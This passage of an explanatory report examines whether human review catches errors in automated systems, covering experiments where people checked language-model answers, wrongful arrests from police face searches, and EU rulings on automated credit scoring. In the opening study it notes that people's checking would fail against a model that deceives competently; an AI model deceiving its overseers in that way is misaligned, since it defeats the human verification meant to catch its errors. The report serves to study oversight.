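In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants gave a first answer, discussed the question with an OpenAI model for as long as they liked, and then answered again. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on three of the four, and participants knew that the model was right most of the time. Participants' accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, still below the model's 75 percent.

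Each participant faced one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong. Of the 192 participants, 72 got that question right, so about 62 percent followed the model. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had switched to the correct answer during the conversation and argued for it. In 40 others, the participant drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from the model's replies. These participants did check the model's answer, but Recchia and colleagues warn that such checking would fail against a model that is consistently wrong or deceives competently.

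Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong but did not improve their accuracy overall.

The second study allowed much more effort. It paid 106 freelancers $17.50 a question to check GPT-4's written answers to 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. GPT-4's answers were again right 75 percent of the time, and participants' final accuracy was 73 or 74 percent, depending on whether they received a list of research questions written by GPT-4. After their research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

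This is a problem for corroboration rules, because these people did look for further evidence outside the model. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, is a plausible explanation. Another is that the questions were too hard for laypeople to research. Only a side group of ten people worked without seeing GPT-4's answer, too few to tell these explanations apart.

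How often people catch an AI's errors depends heavily on how hard the errors are to spot. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, with the original table on the screen. The researchers had written the suggestions and modelled the errors on those that language models make. People left uncorrected 18 percent of mistyped numbers, about 23 percent of numbers taken from the wrong row or year, and 69 percent of errors that required understanding the accounting rules to spot. No group worked without suggestions, so the last figure may reflect the difficulty of the rules more than any trust in AI.

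Half of the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected an AI suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the other participants did, including fewer wrong ones. Beck and colleagues reasonably treat this as a warning that requiring extra effort can discourage people from correcting errors, but this group also rejected fewer correct suggestions and was no less accurate overall. Participants who viewed AI favourably left more errors uncorrected than sceptics did.

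### From volunteers to working reviewers

Online volunteers have little at stake, so they may defer to a machine more than professionals would. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives this some support. It lists four studies that found no automation bias, all with experts doing tasks like those in their own jobs. A few other studies with experts and realistic tasks found only weak evidence of the bias. The survey suggests that many volunteers had no incentive to check properly.

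Incentives alone probably do not explain the difference. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a bonus for accuracy, which changed nothing, although the bonus was only £0.75 and went to the best tenth. A £6 bonus in Recchia's first study also had no detectable effect. Expertise seems a likelier explanation, because experts can check the machine's answer against their own knowledge. But job experience is a poor guide to expertise. Mueller and colleagues cite research in which passport officers matched unfamiliar faces no better than untrained people, while specialist facial examiners did much better.

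The errors in these experiments are artificial too, and for face matching this probably makes human review look better than it is. Howard's and Barragan's labels were wrong at random half the time, so many of the errors were ones a viewer could spot. Barragan and colleagues note that modern commercial software would have made no errors on any of their pairs. The false matches it does make are likely to involve lookalikes, which are much harder for a reviewer to catch. Errors are also rare in actual use, and people tend to miss things that rarely appear. I therefore expect specialists to defer less than these volunteers did, but ordinary staff reviewing an accurate face recognition system to catch a smaller share of errors than the volunteers did.

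A reviewer who wants to make as few errors as possible often does best by deferring to the system. If Hua's participants had copied the system every time, they would have scored 92.3 percent instead of 78.9. Out of every 1,000 pairs, they corrected about 20 of the system's 77 errors but gave wrong answers on about 154 pairs that the system had got right. It is also reasonable for such a reviewer to lower the threshold and accept a weaker resemblance when an accurate system reports a match, because the report makes a match more probable.

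Problems arise when a judge or supervisor treats the reviewer's answer as a second piece of evidence, even though it already reflects the machine's answer. A reviewer who always copied a highly accurate system would make few errors, but their agreement would add no evidence. This problem grows as AI improves. The models in Recchia's studies date from 2023 and are far weaker than those of 2026. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more hopeful experiment, in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. They concluded that part of the success probably came from things the people knew and the model did not. A better model leaves fewer such gaps for a reviewer to fill, and the reviewer has more reason to defer to it.

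## Policing: how a face match produces its own confirmation

Several people are involved before a face match leads to an arrest. A detective picks an image and has software search a database, somebody chooses among the candidates, a witness looks at a lineup, and a judge reads a warrant application. Most of these people know or can guess what the previous step produced. The finished file may hold three or four items of evidence against one person that all stem from a single search.

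Christopher Gatlin, of St. Louis, spent 16 months in jail because of such a file. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) describes his case in detail, and a police camera recorded the most important step in it.

### From a masked face to a name

Around the end of 2020, two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform outside St. Louis. Feldman suffered a brain injury and told police that he remembered almost nothing. The lead detective, Matthew Shute, studied surveillance video and asked around at homeless shelters without success. Months later he uploaded a still from a blurry video to a facial recognition program as the *probe image*, the picture that the program tries to match. A hood and a surgical mask hid part of the attacker's face, although the program's manual specified a high-quality picture.

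The software converts the probe image into a template, a numerical description of the face, and compares it with those of the photographs on file. Each comparison gets a similarity score, and the candidates usually appear in order of score, as the American Civil Liberties Union's *Amicus Curiae Brief* (2026) in an Ohio murder case explains. The St. Louis database held more than 250,000 mug shots, so a search could only return people whom local police had already arrested. If Feldman's attacker wasn't among them, every candidate was wrong, and the list would have looked much the same. Brooke Lima, Gatlin's public defender, called the program "a search engine that is determined to give you a result". Gatlin was on file because of traffic violations and a burglary charge that prosecutors had dropped.

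Nobody knows how often such searches identify the wrong person. The software is nearly perfect in laboratory tests with clear pictures. But a researcher at New York University told the Post that no one had independently tested it the way police use it, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list.

### The visual comparison

Someone then has to choose a candidate. In a Detroit case, Jennifer Coulson, a trained examiner for the state of Michigan, went through hundreds of photographs that the software had returned and picked Robert Williams as the man on video stealing watches from a shop. She later testified that she "loved his facial hair growth pattern" and the thickness of his lips and cheeks. Williams was innocent, but he may well have looked like the thief, since the software had selected his photograph for that resemblance.

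Police often stop at this step. One report that the Post obtained called an uncorroborated result a "100% match", and in another an officer wrote that police had used the software to "immediately and unquestionably" identify a thief. Louis Kelly, the prosecutor in Florence, Kentucky, defends such judgements by saying that officers must be free to "use common sense". But people are poor at telling unfamiliar lookalikes apart, and in the experiments described earlier, participants accepted a weaker resemblance once they had seen the label "same person". A second officer who knows the first one's decision has the same problem, which matters for the EU's rule that two people must verify certain biometric matches.

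A match can also make detectives less interested in evidence that points to someone else. Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks for robbery in 2019 although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to another man. The Post found no sign that anyone ever charged that man. Yu and Wessler, who work for the ACLU, describe several more cases in which a glance should have ruled out the match. Michael Oliver had tattoos covering both arms, which the man in the picture did not. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant. Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. Tattoos, height and pregnancy are good checks on a face match because two people with similar faces are no more likely to share them than any other two people.

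### Michael Feldman's lineup

On 9 August 2021, three officers visited Feldman with photographs of six men, including Gatlin. Feldman repeated that he remembered very little. He discarded the photographs one by one until two were left, Gatlin's and one of a man with a lighter complexion. Then he discarded Gatlin's too, pointed to the other man and said, "I want to say it's him."

The detectives did not immediately accept this. A few moments later, Feldman took Gatlin's photograph back and said he wasn't sure which of the two it was. Detective Matthew Welle told him to think about the man's complexion, hair and clothes. When Feldman mentioned a hat, Welle encouraged him to cover part of each photograph and imagine both men in a stocking cap. Feldman picked Gatlin and looked up at the officer. Welle said "Okay!" and had him circle and sign the photograph.

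If officers keep a lineup going until the witness picks their suspect, the witness will pick him whether or not he is guilty. The pick then has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and adds almost nothing to the face match. Feldman first chose a man the police did not suspect, which was, if anything, weak evidence in Gatlin's favour. By the end of the visit, the police had a signed identification of Gatlin.

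The police had brought a third officer to run the lineup impartially, but a judge found that Welle had interfered by hinting which photograph showed the suspect. A properly neutral officer would have prevented the hints, but even in a fair lineup, a lookalike can mislead a witness. "Of course they're going to pick him," the psychologist Gary Wells, who studies eyewitness errors, told the Post.

Police can also taint identifications by people who have met the suspect. Alonzo Sawyer's probation officer had met him, so he should have been a stronger check than a stranger. But Maryland police pressured the probation officer into confirming that Sawyer was the man who had attacked a bus driver. He withdrew the identification after Sawyer's wife drove 90 miles to confront him.

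### From "match" to "identified"

Feldman's statement was the only evidence the police had when they filed their complaint. They wrote that Gatlin "has been identified" and did not explain how. When two officers came to his sister's house to arrest him, they asked whether he had a metro card, and he said no. By his account, they looked at each other briefly, and then one took out handcuffs.

Gatlin thinks he was at home with his family on the day of the attack, but eight months had passed and he could not prove it. He also could not pay the $75,000 cash bond. His 16 months in jail include a second period after he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. The video of the lineup surfaced months later, when an officer mentioned it under questioning, although prosecutors and the defence both already had a police report that referred to it. Judge Brian May watched the video in February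 2024 and immediately excluded the identification. At the same hearing, Lima asked Shute whether he thought this had been a reliable way to identify a suspect, and Shute answered, "I do not." Prosecutors dropped the charges in March.

Under the St. Louis policy, face search results are "nonscientific" and "should not be used as the sole basis for any decision". The police complied with the wording of this rule, since they had a match and a witness.

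A match can also seem to gain support when agencies pass it on. Yu and Wessler describe how this happened to Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma. In the winter of 2019 to 2020, somebody impersonated bank customers in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent a picture of the suspect to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in Montgomery County that facial recognition had identified her. Police in the other two counties heard only that she had been "recognized" as a suspect in the Montgomery County case. To them, she appeared to be already under suspicion for the same kind of fraud, but that suspicion came from the same face search.

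The detectives compared the photographs, thought the two women looked similar, and obtained warrants without telling the court about the software. Williams spent six months in jail, although she had never been to Maryland and social media posts placed her in Oklahoma at the time of the crime.

### What the Washington Post counted

To find out how common such arrests are, the Post identified 75 police departments that use facial recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. Records from 17 departments had too little detail to tell whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Of the other 23, 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people identified by the software despite having no independent evidence linking them to the crime. Most of these arrests violated the department's own policy.

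Fifteen out of 23 is about 65 percent, but this is a share of departments, not arrests. A department with one unsupported arrest among a hundred counts the same as a department that never checks anything. With the 17 departments that had poor records included, the share among all 40 could be anywhere from 38 percent, if all 17 always corroborated their matches, to 80 percent, if none did. The sample also isn't random. Departments that keep good records may be more careful, but those that search more often have more chances to break the rule. Clearview AI, a company that searches photographs collected from the internet, has told investors that 3,100 US police departments use its software, so the 23 are a very small share of the departments that use face recognition.

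The count also depends on what "independent" means. In several cases a witness picked the suspect from photographs after the match. The Post apparently did not accept this as an independent link, though many police officers would. The Post's standard is more defensible, for the reasons Wells gives, but treating every lineup pick as corroboration would produce a lower number.

The records contain little information about whether the people arrested were guilty. Police in Florence, Kentucky, made four arrests that the Post considered uncorroborated. One of those arrested pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were still open when the article appeared. The investigation is therefore good evidence that police in many places ignore their own corroboration rules, but it doesn't show how many innocent people they arrest as a result.

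### The known wrongful arrests

In January 2025, the Post knew of eight wrongful arrests. By April 2026, Yu and Wessler had listed 14, from the arrest of Parks in February 2019 to that of Beau Burgess, whom Orlando police arrested in August 2025. In at least seven of these cases, a witness picked the innocent person from a lineup that the face search had tainted. In others, including Kimberlee Williams's, the only confirmation was an officer's comparison of the photographs. The ACLU represents several of the people on the list and campaigns against police use of the technology, but the cases are named and public.

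More cases have surfaced since. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reports on "Nick", a 38-year-old man whom sheriff's officers in Jacksonville wrongly pursued. He and Alain Vizcay Osorio, whose lawsuit in Kentucky is discussed below, bring the total to at least 16.

Police in the same part of Florida also built the case against Robert Dillon, a Fort Myers resident who is on the April list. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in his lawsuit, an algorithm flagged him as the man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. He told police that he had been more than 300 miles away. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* describes the match as the key evidence police used against this alibi. The police thus used the match to discredit an alibi, which is the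 kind of evidence that can expose a wrong match. Waagmeester (2026) reports in *Florida law enforcement relied too heavily on AI, falsely arrested a suspect* that the arrest came eight months after the search, so the police had plenty of time to investigate the alibi.

Angela Lipps of Tennessee makes a similar accusation against police in Fargo, North Dakota. She spent nearly six months in jail over bank thefts in a state she says she had never visited. In September 2026 she sued the city and a detective for $10 million, alleging that they pursued her despite evidence that she was in Tennessee at the time (Agraz, 2026, *Tennessee Grandmother Jailed Nearly Six Months After AI Facial Recognition Match*). No court has ruled on that claim yet.

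Jason Vernau is one of the Post's eight but is not on the ACLU's list, presumably because the software identified him correctly. Miami police were looking for someone who had cashed a fraudulent $36,000 cheque. They ran a search on a man in a bank's security video, correctly identified him as Vernau, and held him for three days in July 2024. But the bank had sent them the wrong clip, which showed Vernau at the branch that day to cash a legitimate cheque for $1,500. More examiners could have confirmed the match without finding the mistake, which was in the link between the picture and the crime. Police could have found it by checking the time stamp on the transaction.

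Seven of the eight people the Post identified were Black. In federal tests in 2019, some programs misidentified Black and Asian people up to 100 times as often as white men, although the best current programs show very small differences, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. If a program makes more errors for one group, a match against someone in that group needs stronger support from other evidence.

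### What the judge does not see

In the United States, a judge must find probable cause before issuing a warrant to search a home or arrest someone. The judge decides from an affidavit, an officer's sworn statement of the evidence. Unlike the officers, the judge has no stake in the investigation and could ask what supports a face match, but only if the affidavit mentions it.

This happened in Cleveland in 2024, in a case that an Ohio appeals court later decided in *State v. Tolbert* (Calabrese, 2025). On 14 February, a street camera filmed a man in dark Adidas clothes shooting another man, who later died. Detectives followed the gunman on video as he went back towards 403 East 152nd Street. Six days later, on a live camera, they saw a man with a similar build, hairstyle, clothes and walk leave that area and go to a shop. They sent stills from the shop's video to a fusion centre, where police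 agencies share intelligence, and the centre searched for the man's face with Clearview's software. The search returned eight photographs, two of them of Qeyeon Tolbert, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025). Detectives understood that Tolbert was on parole at an apartment at number 403.

In his affidavit, Detective Michael Legg wrote that "utilizing the Fusion center they received an identification". He did not mention facial recognition or the photographs of other people. He also left out the disclaimer on the centre's report that investigators should treat results as leads and "independently verify identifications". The judge signed the warrant the same day, and officers found a 9 mm pistol and a black Adidas jumpsuit in the apartment.

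The disclaimer is partly to blame, because it also described the report as "for internal use only" and barred using search results in any court filing. A detective who followed this instruction would have left the match out of the affidavit and relied on his other evidence. Legg instead used the result and hid where it came from, so the judge had little chance of assessing it. In its brief, the ACLU accuses him of having "scrubbed his affidavit of any mention of the technology".

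Tolbert asked the trial court to exclude the evidence from the search. Under *Franks v. Delaware*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision, a court reviewing such a request must decide whether the officer made a false statement in the affidavit knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth and, if so, whether the rest of the affidavit would still establish probable cause. An omission counts as a false statement if the officer meant it to mislead or was reckless about whether it would.

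In January 2025, the trial judge compared the fusion centre to an anonymous informant and excluded the evidence without answering either question. The appeals court reversed the decision in September because the judge had not answered them. It also told the judge to consider whether Legg had concealed a significant inference by turning a "likely match" into an identification. It did not decide whether a face match can support a search warrant. On 6 January 2026, the trial judge excluded the evidence again, this time finding that the affidavit contained deliberately false or reckless statements and that the rest of it was not enough to support the warrant. The State appealed three days later and filed its brief in March.

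The police had a much better case against Tolbert than against Gatlin, since they had traced the gunman to the neighbourhood before running any search. But even a perfect match would only have identified the man who went to the shop. The detectives linked that man to the killing based on their opinion that he looked, dressed and walked like the gunman. Tolbert's lawyers say video from the night of the shooting shows the suspect entering and leaving a different building, number 363. A judge who knew all this might still have signed the warrant. If so, an honest affidavit would have protected evidence in a murder case that Legg put at risk by leaving this information out.

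Tolbert could challenge the search because the prosecutor eventually told his lawyers about it, but many defendants never find out. The ACLU's brief cites a 2024 Post investigation of more than 1,000 criminal cases in 15 states, which found that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the software. At the start of 2025, only seven states had laws that explicitly required disclosure. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* warns that by the time defence lawyers see the file, it may consist of "clean" evidence that police found later, such as a car or a confession. The lawyers then have no reason to ask how the police came to suspect their client.

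### Osorio v. Kilmer

In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky addressed the missing corroboration and the incomplete warrant application. Osorio was arrested for cheque fraud in 2024, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. He then sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. Kilmer works for the police department in Florence, where the Post had found four uncorroborated arrests. According to Osorio's complaint, the department's policy treats matches only as leads.

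Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the lawsuit, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also saw "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have obtained a warrant if he had "painted a full picture" of how he had identified Osorio. At this stage, he denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from being sued for damages unless they violated a clearly established right. Kilmer had argued that no such right existed here.

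The ruling makes it riskier for a detective to ignore a corroboration rule, because the detective may have to defend doing so in court. But it is an early decision by a single trial judge, and Kilmer denies wrongdoing. It also concerns a match with no corroboration at all. If a detective shows the match to a witness and the witness identifies that person, the detective can still argue that the match was corroborated.

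### Detroit's rule on lineups

Detroit has tried to fix this problem. Its police policy had barred arrests based on a face match alone since 2019, but officers still arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 and Porcha Woodruff in 2023. In June 2024 the city settled Williams's lawsuit for $300,000 and agreed that officers must collect independent evidence before they seek an arrest warrant for someone the software has identified. Yu and Wessler explain that a face match and a photo lineup are not enough by themselves under the new rules. Shute and Welle could not have met this standard with the evidence they had against Gatlin.

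Indiana has enacted a similar protection. A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. Maryland's 2024 law requires "independently obtained" evidence, which a detective could read as allowing a lineup. Detroit's rule is better because it names the specific combination that has misled police before, so a supervisor or judge can check for it without deciding whether two pieces of evidence are independent.

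Detroit police now rarely use the software. Biometric Update reports 136 searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. Only one of the nine produced a lead. Some of this decline came before the settlement, and the lawsuits and bad publicity probably contributed. The ACLU's list has no Detroit arrest after Woodruff's, which is encouraging, but with so few searches there were few chances for a mistake. The figures also don't show whether the police have solved fewer crimes. Victoria Camille, a member of the city's police oversight board, is content for the software to be a "last resort".

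More than 20 US cities and other jurisdictions have banned police use of facial recognition entirely. Enforcing even a ban depends on someone noticing when officers break it. The Online News Association's *Arrested by AI*, a prize page for the Post's investigation, reports that police in Austin and San Francisco quietly asked neighbouring agencies to run searches their own cities had prohibited.

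### The police reply, and how to test it

Police and prosecutors reply that the software solves serious crimes and that the known mistakes are few. The New York department alone found 2,510 possible matches in 2019, while the ACLU's nationwide list, covering more than six years, has 14 names. They also blame the mistakes on investigators. St. Louis County police say they train officers to find independent evidence and require a supervisor to review these cases. The Michigan State Police say they rely on investigators to corroborate the leads the agency supplies.

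Face searches can help solve crimes. Federal investigators used them after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, and then gathered phone location data, social media posts and other evidence. The investigation led to more than 1,200 convictions. The location data was proper corroboration because a phone's location does not depend on what its owner looks like.

The comparison of 14 mistakes with thousands of matches is much weaker. Most searches don't lead to an arrest, so the mistakes should be compared with the number of arrests that followed a match, which nobody has published. The 14 also include only cases that became public, and defendants who never learn about a search can't complain about it. Many of the people on the list had unusually good proof of innocence because they lived in another state or looked obviously different from the suspect. An innocent person who resembles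 the suspect, lives nearby and has no alibi is much less likely to be cleared or to make the news.

Investigators deserve blame in many of these cases, most of all in Vernau's, where the software made no mistake. But their failures are no defense of the corroboration rule, because the rule relies on investigators to catch the software's errors. Nor are investigators always at fault, since a careful detective can run a proper lineup and still have a witness sincerely identify a lookalike.

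Better records could settle much of this. A department would need to log every search, including the probe image, the full list of candidates, the person it pursued, and any other evidence it had at the time of arrest. It would later need to establish whether each match was right, using evidence such as DNA or phone records. As an invented example, suppose police pursued 40 wrong matches. If detectives dropped 30 of them before an arrest, the other 10 would have led to arrests, a follow rate of 25 percent, and the police reply would look strong. If they dropped only five, they would have arrested 35 innocent people, a follow rate of almost 90 percent.

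Researchers could use the same log to test the main claim about investigators, that the software makes them less careful. They could compare how often detectives checked an alibi after a face match and after an anonymous tip. Comparing how often witnesses picked innocent suspects after each kind of lead would directly measure the effect of lookalikes.

Kentucky has taken a step towards this. A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet requires police to keep up-to-date records of all facial recognition examinations. It also requires a minimum accuracy in every demographic group, based on federal tests, but leaves the percentage blank for each department to fill in. Those tests measure the software, so departments would have to test their officers separately. They could slip pictures of volunteers into ordinary casework, as Dror and Wertheim did with fingerprints, and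 include some volunteers who have no photograph in the database. Every candidate the software returned for those volunteers would be wrong, so the department could count how many its detectives wanted to pursue. It would stop each test before anyone contacted a real person.

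## Credit: how a score decides a case that a person signs

A detective who doubts a face match can still look for phone records or check an alibi. A bank employee handling a loan application may have no chance to look for other evidence, because the bank may have decided in advance what happens to everyone with a low score.

### From payment history to refusal

A credit agency collects records of how people have handled loans and bills, and sells companies a *score*, which estimates the probability that a person will pay. The German agency SCHUFA groups people with similar characteristics and assumes that each person will behave as their group has. The consumer federation vzbv (2026) calls this statistical profiling, and notes that companies use the scores for purchases on account as well as for loans.

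The lender then chooses a *cut-off*, the score at which it stops lending. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it earns €100 on a loan the borrower repays and loses €900 on one the borrower doesn't. If p is the probability of default, the expected profit in euros is

100 × (1 − p) − 900 × p = 100 − 1,000p

This is positive only if p is below 10 percent, so the lender sets its cut-off there. It refuses an applicant with a predicted risk of 12 percent, although 88 out of 100 such people would have repaid. So a refusal can make business sense and rest on an accurate score, and still be wrong about the person. The score itself may also be wrong, for instance because the agency recorded somebody else's debt.

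People can affect the result at several points. An employee may type in the applicant's income before the software calculates anything. A loan officer may weigh the score against other evidence and override it. After a refusal, the applicant may complain and get someone to look at the case again. But if the software refuses everyone who misses the cut-off, the loan officer sees only the people who passed, and the employee who signs the refusal letters reviews those cases in name only.

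The bank is also unlikely to notice these mistakes. It learns about a bad approval when the borrower defaults, but a refused applicant has no loan to repay, so repayment records can't show that a refusal was wrong. This makes the follow rate for wrong refusals very hard to measure.

Good supporting evidence does exist in lending. A payslip or a record of rent payments can be right when the agency's file is wrong.

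### The SCHUFA judgment

The leading European case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to show her the data it held and to erase entries she considered false. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms but, citing trade secrecy, refused to disclose which factors it had used and how it had weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

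Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to intervene. OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU Court of Justice whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* (Noguera, 2024) introduces and reproduces the judgment of 7 December 2023. Noguera explains that a bank employee had made the final decision, and that companies had assumed until the judgment that Article 22 did not apply to them if a person made the final decision.

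The court considered each of the article's conditions. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the court read the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. To assess whether a score affects people significantly, the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses a consumer with an insufficient score "in almost all cases". It concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract.

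The judges wanted to close a gap in protection that could leave applicants with no explanation of their score. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it would not have made a decision. The bank might have to explain the score but could not, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

The judgment also settled the dispute over whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right that people must invoke. It is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody complains. An agency whose score is decisive needs one of the article's exceptions: contractual necessity, authorisation by law, or explicit consent.

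Under the court's reasoning, the automated decision is made before the bank employee opens the file, so the employee's signature cannot undo it. The employee still matters indirectly, because the score would no longer be decisive if a bank's staff regularly lent to people with low scores but good payslips. A lender that wants to rely on its staff therefore has to show that they change outcomes, which is harder to fake than showing that they were present.

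### What "strongly" leaves open

The judgment describes in different ways how much a score must influence the lender's decision. The lender "draws strongly" on the score, the score plays "a determining role", and a low score leads to refusal in almost all cases. A bank that refused 70 percent of people with low scores would arguably meet the first description but not the last. The court also did not say whether to look at a lender's general practice or at what happened to one applicant, or who must prove the score's influence.

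PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes how German courts disagreed on these points. A court in Leipzig held in May 2024 that an abstract risk of decisive influence was enough. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court in Bayreuth presumed that a company that pays for scores is substantially influenced by them, unless SCHUFA proves otherwise, and awarded the claimant €3,000.

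Appeal courts were much stricter. According to OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), it is not enough that a score might have influenced a decision. The Munich appeal court (OLG München, 2025) would not stop SCHUFA from scoring a man who had not shown that any particular decision rested at least substantially on his score. Banking law gave these courts an argument, because German lenders must also consider factors such as income and assets before they grant credit. But the law leaves open how much weight those factors must carry, and a lender can collect a payslip without letting it affect the decision.

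Under the strict approach, a refused applicant who has nothing but a letter must provide evidence that only the lender has, such as how often it lends to people below its cut-off.

### A refusal within a minute

In an Austrian case, the timing of a refusal was evidence that it was automated. On 17 October 2023, a service company applied online for an electricity and gas contract on a customer's behalf. Within one minute, the supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft, sent one message welcoming the customer and another refusing him because of his credit rating. The supplier had automatically requested a score from the agency KSV1870, whose higher scores indicate worse credit. The customer said his score was 403. A later letter from the supplier suggested that it automatically refused everyone with a score of 400 or more.

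heise's *Schufa ruling sets a precedent* reports that KSV's terms left the assessment of creditworthiness to its business partners, but the supplier referred to KSV's score. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), found that no person could have examined the application, queried the database, decided and written a message in one minute. In September 2025 it ruled that KSV had made an unlawful automated decision about the man, and it barred KSV from calculating scores about him for such decisions unless he consents.

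The authority nevertheless allowed the supplier to refuse applicants automatically, as necessary for entering into a contract. The supplier received at least 6,000 applications a month. At 30 minutes each, checking them by hand would take 3,000 hours, the work of about 18 full-time employees. The authority considered that unreasonable.

This calculation assumes that staff would have to check every application, but they could let the software approve people and check only those it was about to refuse. If, for illustration, that were one applicant in ten, the 600 checks would take 300 hours, or the work of about two employees. The supplier might still have found this too expensive, but the authority should have considered it before calling full automation necessary.

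After the customer complained, KSV checked his score by hand and improved it. The supplier offered him a different tariff in January 2024, almost three months after the refusal, but he had already signed a less favourable contract elsewhere. The authority held that this satisfied his right to human intervention, because nobody can contest a refusal before it happens. That may be a correct reading of the law, but a review that comes after the customer has had to find another supplier does little to prevent the harm.

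The ban covers only this customer's data. noyb (2025), the privacy organisation that represented him, said at the time that the decision was not final and that it expected the companies to appeal.

### Good credit, no card

Hamburg's data protection authority dealt with a different kind of error in the same month. A financial company's software had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit. When they asked why, the company did not explain the decisions adequately. The authority fined the company €492,000, according to HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), and the company accepted the fine. The amount was considerably lower because the company had cooperated and improved its procedures.

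The fine was for failing to explain the refusals, so it gave the company no direct reason to have a person check the software's decisions. Explanations can still expose errors. A customer who learns that a supposed unpaid bill caused the refusal can produce the receipt, which is independent evidence that the software didn't have.

In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice clarified what such an explanation must contain. The case concerned an Austrian woman who could not get a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the summary of the ruling in the KSV decision by the Datenschutzbehörde, Austria's data protection authority, neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every processing step is enough, but telling people how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

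Sweden's authority had already applied a similar standard to the payment company Klarna in 2022. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, describes how Klarna listed the types of data it used but omitted the circumstances that always lead to refusal, which the authority also wanted to see. This demand is useful because a list of automatic refusals would also show where a lender's staff have no say.

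### The rulings of 2026

Courts in both countries have since made the right to an explanation depend on an actual refusal. In June 2026, Austria's highest administrative court ruled in the case of a man whose score a mail-order company had requested in 2019 (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). The data protection authority had ordered the credit agency to explain its scoring to him, and a lower court dismissed the agency's appeal because such scores could be decisive for the agency's customers. The higher court overturned that ruling because the lower court had not established that anyone had made a concrete decision about the man.

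Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, ruled on four cases against SCHUFA on 21 October. *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026) explains that the agency had given the claimants tables of their scores, the corresponding probabilities of payment, and the types of data it had used. The claimants also wanted to know how the scoring worked, and the appeal court in Dresden had largely agreed with them. The Bundesgerichtshof partly set aside its judgments and sent the cases back, because people can demand this deeper explanation only if a score has had real consequences for them.

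The court also made those consequences much easier to prove. Hubrig (2026) explains in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* that if SCHUFA transmits a score and a refusal follows promptly, courts will presume that the score caused it. Applicants no longer need the bank's internal documents to show this. According to Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, the judges named six appeal courts that had asked too much of consumers. They also rejected SCHUFA's blanket claim to trade secrecy.

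The presumption answers the main objection to the stricter appeal courts, and it would have helped the Austrian energy customer. But it depends on speed, so a lender that leaves a refusal on an employee's desk for two weeks might avoid it even if the employee never opens the file. Hubrig's main complaint is that people can't inspect the calculation until they have already lost a loan or a flat because of it. Earlier access matters for accuracy as well as privacy, since someone who finds a mistake before the decision can have it corrected.

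A new German rule on scoring, section 37a of the federal data protection act, took effect on 20 November 2026. Lawmakers wanted it to provide the legal authorisation that the SCHUFA judgment requires. In February the industry association Bitkom (2026) complained that the draft failed to create legal certainty. If courts uphold the rule, agencies will be able to produce decisive scores without consent. The judgment would still require the law to let people obtain human intervention and challenge the result, but the value of those safeguards would again depend largely on what the human reviewer can do.

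### What loan officers do with discretion

In *Information or Insurance?*, Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2012) examined 6,669 credit assessments of small businesses at nine Swiss banks that used the same rating model and left loan officers free to depart from its score. The officers reversed roughly one in five of the rating changes that came from changes in a company's figures, so they did not just accept the model's output.

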